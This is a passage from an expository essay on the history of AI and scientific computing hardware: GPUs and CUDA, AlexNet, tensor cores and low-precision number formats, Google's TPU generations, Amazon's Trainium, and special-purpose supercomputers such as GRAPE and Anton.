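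Ian Buck, one of the three researchers, had by then moved to Nvidia, where he led the development of CUDA. CUDA, released in 2007, let people program a GPU in a version of the language C without having to present their calculations as graphics operations. Calculations in the same group could now share a small, fast memory, which made sums much easier. Programmers still had to plan the movement of data carefully. In one of Raina and colleagues' tests, multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers took about 20 milliseconds, most of it spent copying data to and from the graphics card.

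In 2005 a high-end graphics card cost between $200 and $500, because millions of people bought cards for games. Gamers also paid for a new generation every year or two, and each generation could run programs written for the previous one. CNAPS had a similar arrangement of processors, but only neural-network researchers and a few other specialists had a reason to buy it.

### The first speed-ups

GPUs were only slightly better than CPUs at first. Steinkraus and colleagues found that an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra trained their 1,000-unit network 3.3 times as fast as a Pentium 4 running ordinary code. Intel's tuned matrix library made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, so the card was only about 1.5 times as fast as a well-programmed CPU. With 200 units in the middle layer, the tuned Pentium was faster than the card.

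An ATI graphics card was seven times as fast as the ordinary code, but its 24-bit numbers were too imprecise for training, which changes the weights by tiny amounts. Near 1, the card's numbers were about 0.000015 apart, so rounding erased a change of 0.000005. These lost changes doubled the network's error rate. The card was still as accurate as the CPU at running a trained network.

*High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006) turned convolution into matrix multiplication. The program copied each image patch into a row of one matrix, put the filters in another, and multiplied the two. This wasted memory because neighbouring patches overlap, but it let the program use matrix routines already tuned for speed. Training became 2.4 to 3 times faster on a CPU and 3.1 to 4.1 times faster on a GPU, so more of the gain came from rearranging the calculation than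 from changing the chip.

In 2009, Raina and colleagues reported that a GTX 280 GPU trained networks 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core CPU. For a network with 45 million weights, a million training examples took 29 minutes on the GPU and more than a day on the CPU. The gain was only about tenfold for networks in which each unit took input from a small patch of an image, because training them involved many small matrix multiplications.

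The GPU's peak speed was less than 20 times that of the two CPU cores, so the largest speed-ups must have come partly from inefficient use of the CPU. In 2010 researchers at Intel, which had a commercial interest in the result, tuned 14 kinds of calculation for both types of chip and found that the GTX 280 was on average only 2.5 times as fast as a four-core Intel processor. Neural networks gained more than most programs, but claims of a hundredfold advantage over CPUs were exaggerated.

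### From 1,000 machines to three

CPUs could also train large networks if a company had enough of them. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion weights for three days on 1,000 Google machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total. The network learned from 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. One of its units came to respond to human faces. Used alone as a face detector, it classified 81.7% of test images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Other units responded to human bodies and to cats, which made the experiment famous when Google publicised it in 2012.

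A year later Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, trained networks of this size in a couple of days on three servers. Each had four Nvidia GTX 680 GPUs and two four-core CPUs, for a total of 12 GPUs and 24 CPU cores. Later accounts often understate the hardware. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), for example, lists four GPUs and two CPU cores.

The Register (2013), citing the magazine *Wired*, put the system's cost at about $20,000, compared with $1 million for Google's machines. The $20,000 must refer to a small version of the system, because the complete cluster had 16 servers, and its 64 GPUs alone would have cost about $32,000 at their launch price of $499 each.

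Coates and colleagues had to change the network to get this speed. In Google's design, each unit looked at its own patch of the image, so most entries in the full table of weights were zero. Their first program for such a table reached 300 billion operations a second on GPUs capable of more than a trillion. They then grouped units that shared the same patch into blocks, which turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplications without the zeros. This raised the speed of the main calculations to between 700 and 885 billion operations a second.

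The servers also needed a faster network. Copying 250 million weights between machines over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least eight seconds, while a GPU could process an image in milliseconds. Coates and colleagues used InfiniBand, a type of connection common in supercomputers.

The researchers could now train larger networks than they knew how to use well. With all 16 servers, they trained a network of 11 billion weights in about three days, but it performed slightly worse than their network of 1.8 billion weights. The larger network's best face detector was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the smaller network's, and its best cat detector was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 73%.

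### AlexNet

The experiment that changed most researchers' minds used only two GPUs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now called AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and were allowed five guesses per photograph. According to LeCun, AlexNet cut the error rate from 25% to 16%, and within two years almost everyone in computer vision was using convolutional networks.

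AlexNet had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network was too big for one card, so its designers split it between the two. The cards' memory was one of the main limits on the network's size.

GPUs were only one reason for the result. LeCun also credits better training methods, larger datasets and free software that let other researchers reproduce the work. The Google experiment shows that CPUs could have supplied enough computing power. But a run that took six days on two GPUs would have taken two months on hardware a tenth as fast, and researchers need many runs to find a design that works. GPUs made that many runs practical for a university group.

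Hooker calls the GPU's usefulness for neural networks a fluke. That is true of the chip's original purpose but less true of its design, because graphics and neural networks both consist largely of multiplying and adding many independent numbers. Although the GPU, unlike ANNA, was not designed for neural networks, researchers could use it for kinds of network that its makers had never considered.

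### Tensor cores and fewer bits

As AI became a large market, Nvidia began designing GPUs specifically for it. The V100's instruction for multiplying small matrices runs on tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced with that chip in 2017. These circuits multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the results in 32 bits. Training programs usually also keep a more precise copy of the weights, so that tiny changes accumulate instead of vanishing as they did on the ATI card.

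Multiplication takes much less work at low precision. Long multiplication multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, and a simple circuit does the same with bits. A standard 32-bit number has 24 significant bits, so multiplying two of them involves 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of bits. A 16-bit number has 11 significant bits, which gives 121 pairs. Nvidia's 4-bit format has two, which gives four pairs.

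A 4-bit number in this format can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor so that the format can cover a useful range. With a factor of 0.005, for example, the block can represent weights between −0.03 and 0.03. In 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a language model with 12 billion weights mostly in this format and got nearly the same test scores as with 8-bit numbers, though they kept some layers at higher precision.

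The table gives peak speeds from Nvidia's specifications, in trillions of operations a second. These figures exclude the extra speed some chips can gain by skipping zeros.

| GPU | Year | Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 16-bit matrix multiplication | Fastest matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 | 2010 | 1.6 | No tensor cores | No tensor cores |
| V100 | 2017 | 15.7 | 125 | 125 (16-bit) |
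| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 (8-bit) |
| B200 | 2024 | 80 | 2,500 | 10,000 (4-bit) |
| Rubin | 2026 | 130 | 4,000 | 35,000 (4-bit) |

Nvidia advertises a higher speed of 50,000 trillion operations a second for Rubin when it runs finished models. This speed relies on compressing the data during the calculation. AMD's competing MI455X, also from 2026, has a peak speed of 40,000 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers.

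Between the V100 and Rubin, the peak speed of matrix multiplication rose 280-fold, while that of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rose only about eightfold. If that eightfold gain represents general progress, from better manufacturing, bigger chips and higher power use, specialisation accounts for the remaining factor of about 34. Expanding the tensor cores faster than the rest of the chip contributed a factor of roughly four, and moving from 16 to 4 bits contributed a factor of nearly nine (the unrounded factors multiply to about 34).

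This split probably overstates the contribution of specialisation, because Nvidia could have used the tensor cores' transistors to speed up ordinary arithmetic instead. Speed per transistor gives another estimate. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, about 110 times as many as the GTX 580, but it multiplies matrices about 22,000 times as fast as the older chip does ordinary arithmetic. Each transistor therefore contributes about 200 times as much speed, because of lower precision, tensor cores and, to a small extent, faster clocks.

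Memory speed has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. The GTX 580 could read 192 billion bytes a second and Rubin can read 22 trillion, about 115 times as many. To reach its peak speed, the GTX 580 had to do about eight operations for every byte it fetched, whereas Rubin has to do about 1,600. Large matrix multiplications can reuse each number often enough to reach that ratio, but many other calculations can't, so they leave most of the chip's arithmetic units idle.

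The H100 has little graphics capability left. Only two of its 66 processor clusters can run the shaders that games use. It can still run any CUDA program, but programs that use only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic reach at most about 1/30 of the peak speed of its fastest matrix multiplication. On Rubin, the fraction is about 1/270.

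## Google's TPU

Nvidia made an AI chip by adding matrix units to a graphics processor. Google designed a new chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and installed it in its data centres in 2015. The first version did little except multiply matrices, and it could run neural networks but not train them. Later versions have trained some of the most general AI models in use, although Google settled on the basic design before the transformer existed.

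### A forecast about voice search

Google's engineers had discussed special chips since 2006, but the few programs that could have used them ran almost free on the data centres' spare capacity. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 forecast changed their minds. It predicted that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to run the neural networks that recognised their speech, which would be very expensive with CPUs.

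Google bought GPUs for training and began an urgent project to build its own chip for inference. The target was ten times the performance of a GPU for the same money. The team first tried FPGAs, but they could not compete with GPUs. It then designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months. To avoid delays, it put the chip on a card that plugged into an ordinary server, whose CPU sent the instructions.

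Google was its own customer for the TPU, whereas Adaptive Solutions needed to find buyers for its neural-network chip, CNAPS, in the 1990s. Google could use the TPU for translation, image recognition and search ranking as well as speech, so the investment could pay off even if people never adopted voice search.

### How a systolic array works

The main part of the first TPU is a grid of 256 × 256 cells, each of which multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a running total. Computer scientists call this kind of grid a systolic array, after the pumping of the heart, because numbers move through it in regular pulses.

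A 2 × 2 array works in the same way. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the network has to process two images. Image A has the inputs 1 and 2, and image B has 3 and 4. Each cell stores one weight. The top row holds 2 and 3, the weights for an image's first input, and the bottom row holds 4 and 5, the weights for its second. The left column calculates the first output and the right column the second. For image A, the first output should be 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10.

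In each clock cycle, a cell takes an input from the left and a total from above. It multiplies the input by its weight and adds the product to the total. Then it passes the input to the right and the new total down. Each image's second input enters one cycle after its first, so that it reaches its cell at the same time as the correct total.

| Clock cycle | Top left (weight 2) | Top right (weight 3) | Bottom left (weight 4) | Bottom right (weight 5) |
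|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | | | |
| 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 + 2 × 4 = **10** | |
| 3 | | 3 × 3 = 9 | 6 + 4 × 4 = **22** | 3 + 2 × 5 = **13** |
| 4 | | | | 9 + 4 × 5 = **29** |

The numbers in bold leave the bottom of the array as results: 10 and 13 for image A, 22 and 29 for image B. The array has done eight multiplications but read each of the four inputs from memory only once. With a long series of images, every cell would be busy in every cycle except at the beginning and the end.

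The full-sized array reads each input once and uses it in 256 multiplications, which saves a lot of energy. Each of the 65,536 cells does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so at 700 million cycles a second the array can do up to 92 trillion operations a second.

Control circuits take up only 2% of the chip's area. The chip has about a dozen instructions, and a single one can occupy the array for thousands of cycles. It has none of the hardware that a CPU uses to predict which instructions and data it will need next.

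A larger array would not have been faster. One of Google's networks used a 600 × 600 table of weights, which the array has to process in blocks. Blocks of 256 × 256 cover the table in nine steps of 2 microseconds each, or 18 microseconds in total. Blocks of 512 × 512 would need only four steps, but each would take four times as long because the chip would have to load four times as many weights. The total would be 32 microseconds, and about two-thirds of the cells would do no useful work.

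### The 2017 evaluation

Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six Google programs that made up 95% of the chip's use. Two were multilayer perceptrons, in which every output of a layer depends on every input. Two were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward. The other two were convolutional networks, one of them from AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. The team compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU from the same data centres.

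| Program | Share of TPU use | Uses of each weight per fetch | Trillion operations a second | Speed relative to CPU | Speed relative to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron 1 | 61% (both) | 200 | 12.3 | 41 | 17 |
| Perceptron 2 | | 168 | 9.7 | 19 | 60 |
| LSTM 1 | 29% (both) | 64 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 8 |
| LSTM 2 | | 96 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Convolutional 1 | 5% (both) | 2,888 | 86.0 | 40 | 25 |
| Convolutional 2 | | 1,750 | 14.1 | 71 | 26 |

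On average, weighted by how much Google used each program, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. It did 83 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 29 times as much as the GPU. Including the power of the server that controlled the accelerators lowers the per-watt figures to 34 and 16.

Four of the six programs ran far below the peak speed because the chip could not fetch weights fast enough. The array could do about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps in the time it took to fetch one weight. A perceptron uses each weight once per request. The first perceptron handled requests in groups of 200, which limited it to 200/1,350 of the peak, or 15%. It reached 13%. The LSTMs reused their weights even less. The convolutional networks reused theirs far more, and one of the two reached 93% of the peak. The other ran slower, with many layers too narrow to fill the array.

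Larger groups of requests would have made better use of each weight, but users would have had to wait longer. The first perceptron had to answer nearly all requests within 7 milliseconds. Within that limit, the CPU and the GPU could take only 16 requests at a time, which held them to about 40% of their top speed. The TPU could take 200 at a time and ran at 80% of its top speed.

Google's engineers estimated that the GPU's faster type of memory would have made the TPU two to three times as fast overall, while a faster clock alone would have made almost no difference.

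The comparison probably overstates the TPU's advantage. Google designed the chip for its own programs, and in the tests the CPU used more precise arithmetic than the TPU. When the engineers rewrote one program to use 8-bit numbers on the CPU, it ran about 3.5 times faster. If every program had gained as much, the TPU would still have done 12 to 24 times as much work per watt as the CPU, a very large gap for two commercial chips of the same period.

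### The networks changed and the array stayed

Sceptics expected a chip like the TPU to become obsolete quickly, because designing, making and installing an accelerator takes two to three years and neural networks were changing faster than that. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) records how Google's use of the chips changed.

| Type of network | July 2016 (inference) | April 2019 (both) | February 2020 (inference) | October 2022 (training) |
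|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons and recommendation models | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| Recurrent networks, such as LSTMs | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Convolutional networks | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformers | None | 21% | 28% | 57% |

The columns mix training with inference, so small differences between them mean little, but they clearly show the rise of the transformer. Google's researchers introduced it in 2017, two years after the first TPU went into service. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 transformers made up 74% of the work on Google's training TPUs, and recurrent networks less than 0.5%.

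A transformer compares each fragment of a text with other fragments and then passes every fragment through ordinary layers, and both steps are mostly matrix multiplication. During training, it processes all the fragments of a passage at once, whereas an LSTM has to finish one before starting the next. The chip can therefore use each of the transformer's weights many times after fetching it. The TPU's designers had built its circuits for matrix multiplication because many kinds of network use it, so the transformer needed no new circuit. DeepMind also used chips of the same basic design to train AlphaZero and AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures.

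### What later versions added

The second TPU, in 2017, could train networks as well as run them. Because 8-bit whole numbers are too coarse for training, Google introduced a 16-bit floating-point format called bfloat16. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a fraction, which sets its precision. The standard 16-bit format has 5 bits for the exponent and 10 for the fraction, whereas bfloat16 has 8 and 7.

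Google had found that range mattered more than exactness in neural networks. With an 8-bit exponent, bfloat16 covers about the same range as a 32-bit number, so tiny changes to the weights do not round to zero. The shorter fraction also reduces the circuitry needed for multiplication. Multiplying two bfloat16 numbers involves 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of bits, including each number's unstored leading bit, compared with 121 for the standard 16-bit format. The chip adds up the products in 32 bits, as Nvidia's tensor cores do.

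The second TPU also read 700 billion bytes a second from memory instead of 34 billion, which removed the main bottleneck of the first. A programmable vector unit handled calculations other than matrix multiplication.

Large models need many chips at once. Usually, each chip processes part of the training data, and then all the chips combine their corrections to the weights. Google built a router into every TPU and joined the chips in a grid whose opposite edges connect, so no chip is far from any other.

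| Version | Year | Peak 16-bit speed per chip, trillion operations a second | Memory speed per chip, billion bytes a second | Most chips in one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | 700 | 256 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 900 | 1,024 |
| TPU v4 | 2020–21 | 275 | 1,200 | 4,096 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 2,765 | 8,960 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 7,300 | 9,216 |

Faulty parts are a problem in systems this large. A TPU v3 system was unusable until all 1,024 chips and every cable were in place and working. From TPU v4 on, Google connected groups of 64 chips through optical switches, which use tiny movable mirrors to direct light from one fibre to another. The system can reconnect itself in milliseconds to avoid a broken group, or rearrange the grid to suit how a model is split up. The older, fixed grid made it hard to divide large language models efficiently. The optical equipment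 accounted for less than 5% of the system's cost.

Google added another unit, the SparseCore, for work that a systolic array does badly. The recommendation models behind its advertising and YouTube look up words or videos in huge tables. One table might have a row of 100 numbers for each of 80,000 words, and a search query needs only a few rows. These look-ups involve hardly any arithmetic, but they read from scattered places in the memory of many chips. SparseCores take up about 5% of the chip's area. When Google's engineers moved the tables to the memory of the controlling CPUs, one recommendation model ran five to seven times slower on TPU v4.

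The TPU became more versatile as it developed. Google made the SparseCores more general, and they now also manage the exchange of data between chips during transformer training. Google also replaced each pair of restricted arithmetic circuits in the vector unit with four general-purpose ones.

Jouppi and colleagues calculate that the peak speed of a full system rose 3,600-fold between TPU v2 and Ironwood. This figure counts 8-bit operations for Ironwood but 16-bit operations for TPU v2, which doubles the gain. At the same precision, the gain is about 1,800-fold, because Ironwood's system has 36 times as many chips and each is 50 times as fast. The power that a full system can draw rose about 120-fold.

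Meanwhile, GPUs had closed much of the gap. In standard training tests, TPU v4 was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as the same number of Nvidia A100 GPUs from the same year, and the GPUs used 1.3 to 1.9 times as much power. The first TPU had been 15 times as fast as a GPU, but at inference rather than training, so the two comparisons are not directly equivalent. Even so, much of the narrowing must come from the matrix units that Nvidia had since added.

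### TPUs and Trainium in late 2026

In April 2026 Google split its eighth generation of TPUs into a training chip, TPU 8t, and an inference chip, TPU 8i. Google Cloud's *8th generation TPUs* explains that training needs as much arithmetic as possible, while inference needs fast memory and short delays. According to Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, a TPU 8t system links 9,600 chips and has nearly three times the peak speed of an Ironwood system. The TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, three times as much as its predecessor. Google chose that size to hold the data a reasoning model stores about the text it has already processed.

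Both chips can still do either job. In November Google added two more systems, the TPU 8i Max and the TPU 8tx. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the first as suited to very long inputs and the second to confidential inference.

Google trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs. It trained Gemini 2.5 on several 8,960-chip TPU v5p systems across more than one data centre, and the chips made useful progress 93% of the time despite faults and restarts. Vahdat (2026) reports in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that TPUs also have nearly 100 outside customers, including other leading AI laboratories.

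One of these customers is Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million TPUs. A year later, its filing for a stock market listing included about $800 billion in contracts for TPUs and GPUs (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Anthropic estimated that serving customers accounted for less than a third of its computing costs in the first half of 2026.

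Anthropic also uses Trainium, an Amazon accelerator built around a systolic array, like the TPU. Amazon said in October 2025 that it had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips running in a cluster for Anthropic. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Trainium2 and its successor, Trainium3, now process Claude users' requests and generate the practice attempts that the models learn from by trial and error (Chen and Patel (2026), *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*). In the firm's tests, Trainium3 delivered more inference per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 (Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*). Amazon plans to release Trainium4 in the second half of 2027, with ten times the computing performance of Trainium3 and up to 1,152 chips in one tightly linked system.

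None of these companies has given up GPUs. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* that Amazon intends to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over two years. Anthropic has agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

### Cheap arithmetic and fitted models

There is a good case that chips like the TPU made general models possible by making matrix multiplication cheap. At the same precision and utilisation, a training run that takes one month on an Ironwood system would take about 150 years on a TPU v2 system, so nobody would have attempted it. But the chips did not have to be Google's. OpenAI trained its GPT models on Nvidia GPUs, and by 2020 a TPU was less than twice as fast as a GPU. Without TPUs, Google would probably have built similar models at a higher cost.

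Google's engineers also shaped models to fit the chip. In the talk *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google’s TPUv4i*, Patterson (2021) said one benefit of keeping TPU generations compatible is that it "tunes [networks] to the TPU". Google has automated some of this tuning with a program that searches for network designs suited to the hardware. One convolutional network it found ran 1.6 times as fast on TPU v4 as an earlier design, with similar accuracy. In a recommendation model that had left the SparseCores idle a quarter of the time, the program shifted work between the chip's units and improved performance by more than 10%. A gain that large had historically taken more than ten Google experts about half a year.

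Amazon did something similar with Ergo, a language model with 1.1 trillion weights released in December 2026. Between its layers, Ergo applies a simple function that replaces negative numbers with zero and squares the rest. Xie and colleagues note that no other leading open model uses this function and that its main benefit is speed. Amazon designed Ergo together with a new low-latency version of its Trainium3 chip, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch.

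These are small adjustments to known designs, and they probably reduce ability only slightly. A greater risk is the hardware lottery, in which good ideas go undeveloped because they run poorly on existing hardware, as may have happened with capsule networks. Google's record of the TPU's stability cannot rule this out, because more than 90% of the company's training ran on TPUs in 2022, and a type of network that ran badly on them would hardly have appeared in the statistics.

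How well a network suited the TPU does not explain whether it succeeded. Convolutional networks suited the first TPU best, but their share of the work has fallen since 2019. Recurrent networks suited it worst. Google's later chips ran them better, and one was 3.3 times as fast on TPU v4 as on TPU v3, but they disappeared anyway. The transformer did not depend on the TPU, since its inventors trained the first ones on eight Nvidia GPUs. But they wanted a network that could process a whole passage in parallel, which is an advantage only on hardware that can do many calculations at once. The transformer was therefore a better idea partly because such chips already existed.

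Chen and Patel's account of Trainium suggests that a chip's rigidity hinders researchers more than people running finished models. The design of a finished model changes slowly, so Amazon's engineers could make Trainium run it well. Researchers try many variations, each of which may need an operation that nobody has yet programmed for the chip, so Trainium suited them less. Amazon has responded with new software that lets Trainium run ordinary programs written for PyTorch, the most common tool for building neural networks, but Chen and Patel still consider Amazon's software far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

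## Special-purpose and general supercomputers in science

Scientists used supercomputers long before AI companies did. In high-performance computing, thousands of processors on a fast network work together on one large calculation, such as a weather forecast or a simulation of an exploding star. Most supercomputers serve many research groups with different programs, so they have to run all of them reasonably well. A few groups have built machines for one type of calculation. The most successful of these, Anton, simulates the motion of molecules.

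### Benchmarks for general machines

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their speed on Linpack, a test that solves linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Deep Blue reached 11.38 billion operations a second on Linpack. According to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), the leader in November 2026 reached 2.198 exaflops, or 2.198 billion billion operations a second. That is nearly 200 million times Deep Blue's speed.

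A 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits and a 32-bit number about seven. The extra digits matter when a program subtracts nearly equal numbers or adds up small changes over millions of steps. Near one million, for example, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so a computer stores 1,000,000.1 as 1,000,000.125. Subtracting 1,000,000 then gives 0.125 instead of 0.1, an error of 25%. With 64-bit numbers, the error is less than one part in a billion.

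Most of Linpack's work is matrix multiplication, which uses each number many times after fetching it from memory. Many scientific programs, such as simulations of heat or flowing air, link each point in space only to its neighbours and use each number once or twice. A second test, HPCG, imitates these programs. LineShine also ranks first on HPCG, but runs it at 22 million billion operations a second, 1% of its Linpack speed. *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026) gives almost the same ratio for the American machine El Capitan, second in both rankings. A high Linpack score is therefore a poor guide to how fast a supercomputer will run a particular scientific program.

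LineShine uses only CPUs, but the next four machines on the list get most of their speed from GPUs. In 2018, specialised chips for the first time supplied more of the performance of newly listed supercomputers than universal processors did, according to *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*.

### Machines for gravity and molecules

From 1989, astronomers at the University of Tokyo built a series of machines called GRAPE, short for "gravity pipe", to simulate star clusters and the formation of planets. Every star attracts every other, so a cluster of 100,000 stars has about 5 billion pairs with forces to calculate. GRAPE's circuits calculated the forces, and an ordinary computer used them to update the stars' positions. This division worked well because each star needed about 100,000 force calculations for each update.

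Molecular simulations are less suited to GRAPE's approach. Atoms interact strongly only with near neighbours, so tasks other than calculating forces take up more of the time. If force calculations take 90% of the time, a chip that speeds up only those calculations can make the whole simulation at most ten times faster, by Amdahl's law. MDGRAPE-3, a Japanese machine that applied GRAPE's approach to molecules, had 6,144 special chips, according to *On the Feasibility of FPGA Acceleration of Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2018). In 2007, it reached one microsecond of simulated time.

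D. E. Shaw Research, a New York laboratory, designed Anton to speed up the whole molecular dynamics calculation, which treats atoms as points that obey Newton's laws. At each step, the computer calculates the force on every atom and then works out where the atoms will be about 2.5 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) later. Many proteins take microseconds or milliseconds to fold or change shape, and simulating one millisecond takes 400 billion steps.

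Each step of a molecular dynamics simulation depends on the one before, so a computer cannot work on several steps at once. Extra processors can divide up the atoms, but they spend more of each step exchanging data. Perez, Thompson and colleagues (2024) found in *Breaking the mold* that the top speed of these simulations on general-purpose machines had hardly risen since 2010. They call this a case of the hardware lottery, because researchers simulated more atoms, or the same atoms more accurately, when the available computers could not simulate longer times.

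### How Anton divides the work

The first Anton, which began operating in 2008, had 512 chips in an 8 × 8 × 8 grid. Each chip was responsible for the atoms in one box of the simulated space. *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*, by Shaw, Dror and colleagues, describes two main parts of the chip. One had 32 hardwired units that calculated the forces between pairs of atoms. The other had programmable cores that handled chemical bonds, updated the atoms' positions and did the less regular parts of the calculation.

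Electric forces are the most difficult because they act over long distances. The energy of two charges at a distance *r* is proportional to 1/*r*, which Anton, like most programs for molecular dynamics, splits into two parts:

1/*r* = erfc(α*r*)/*r* + erf(α*r*)/*r*

The function erfc falls quickly from 1 towards 0, so the first part is negligible beyond a certain cutoff distance, and the hardwired units can calculate it pair by pair. The second part, which uses erf (1 minus erfc), varies smoothly, so the machine can calculate it on a grid using a Fourier transform, which breaks the pattern of charge into waves. A smaller α means a longer cutoff, with more pairs to calculate, but allows a coarser grid.

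| Cutoff and grid | Time per step, one CPU core | Time per step, 512-chip Anton |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 nanometres, 64 × 64 × 64 points | 88.5 milliseconds | 39.2 microseconds |
| 1.3 nanometres, 32 × 32 × 32 points | 184.5 milliseconds | 15.4 microseconds |

The longer cutoff more than doubled the CPU's time but cut Anton's by 60%, because it moved work from the grid to the hardwired units. With these settings, the tasks that Anton left to its programmable cores took only 4% of the CPU's time. Anton's designers, like those of the gene-matching chip Darwin, chose their method because their circuits handled it so well, even though it was inefficient on a CPU.

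Anton also needed fast communication because each chip exchanged thousands of messages in a typical step. A message took tens of nanoseconds to travel between neighbouring chips, compared with microseconds in an ordinary cluster. The complete state of a 25,000-atom simulation took up only 1.6 megabytes, so it fitted in the chips' own memory.

Anton was accurate enough without standard 64-bit arithmetic. The designers chose a precision for each circuit, from 8 bits for rough distance checks to 86 bits for certain sums. They used fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of binary places, so the order of additions did not affect the result. In one test, they ran a simulation for 400 million steps, reversed every atom's velocity and ran it for another 400 million, and every atom returned exactly to its starting position.

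### Three generations

On a standard test, a protein in water totalling 23,558 atoms, the first Anton simulated 16.4 microseconds of molecular motion a day. This was 35 times as fast as the best result from an ordinary cluster, 0.471 microseconds a day. That cluster used only two of the eight cores in each of its 512 servers, because using more slowed it down. The laboratory's claim of a hundredfold advantage is based on clusters in normal use, which simulated about 0.1 microseconds a day.

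The table combines chip data from *The Anton 3 ASIC* (Adams, Batson and colleagues, 2021) with speeds and leads reported in *Anton 2* (2014) and *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021). The last machine's test speed is converted from the 980,000 steps a second that Perez and colleagues list, at 2.5 femtoseconds a step.

| | Anton 1 | Anton 2 | Anton 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design completed | 2007 | 2012 | 2020 |
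| Hardwired force units per chip | 32 | 76 | 528 |
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 billion | 2 billion | 31.8 billion |
| Power per chip | 30 watts | 190 watts | 360 watts |
| Speed on the 23,558-atom test, microseconds a day | 16.4 (512 chips) | 85 (512 chips) | About 210 (64 chips) |
| Designers' estimate of lead over general-purpose machines | About 100 times | 180 times | Over 100 times |

Unlike the Lisp machines, Anton kept its lead for more than a decade, because general-purpose supercomputers became faster by adding processors, and a simulation of a small molecule cannot use them all. The size of the lead depends on the molecule. *From Byte to Bench to Bedside* (2023) gives a 460-fold advantage for Anton 3 on a system of 2.2 million atoms.

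Anton 3's advantage is smaller when one of its chips is compared with a single GPU. One of its designers told The Next Platform that an Anton 3 chip was about 20 times as fast as an Nvidia A100. On the 23,558-atom test, Acellera's *Performance and benchmarks* gives about 1.8 microseconds of simulated time a day for its own software on an RTX 4090, a gaming card. Anton 3's 64 chips are about 120 times as fast, or less than twice as fast per chip, although the two programs' settings may differ. For small molecules, Anton's main strength is that many chips can work on the same simulation. Researchers who need only many short simulations can run them separately on GPUs, but they cannot join them into one long record of a molecule's motion.

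### What Anton found

In 2009 the laboratory reported the first simulation to cover more than a millisecond of a protein's motion. It followed BPTI, a small protein from cattle, for 1,031 microseconds and took about 105 days at the machine's original speed. The previous record was 10 microseconds, which had taken a conventional supercomputer more than three months. BPTI switched among a few distinct shapes over a thousand times more slowly than it moved within each one, so shorter simulations could not have shown the pattern.

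The laboratory also used Anton to simulate protein folding. In 2011 it published simulations of 12 small, fast-folding proteins, most of which reached shapes close to those found by experiment. In a study published in 2012, researchers at the laboratory took rough models of 24 proteins and simulated each for at least 100 microseconds, hoping it would settle into the correct shape. Most drifted further away. The researchers attributed this to the approximate formulas for the forces between atoms, not the length of the simulations, so faster hardware could not fix the problem.

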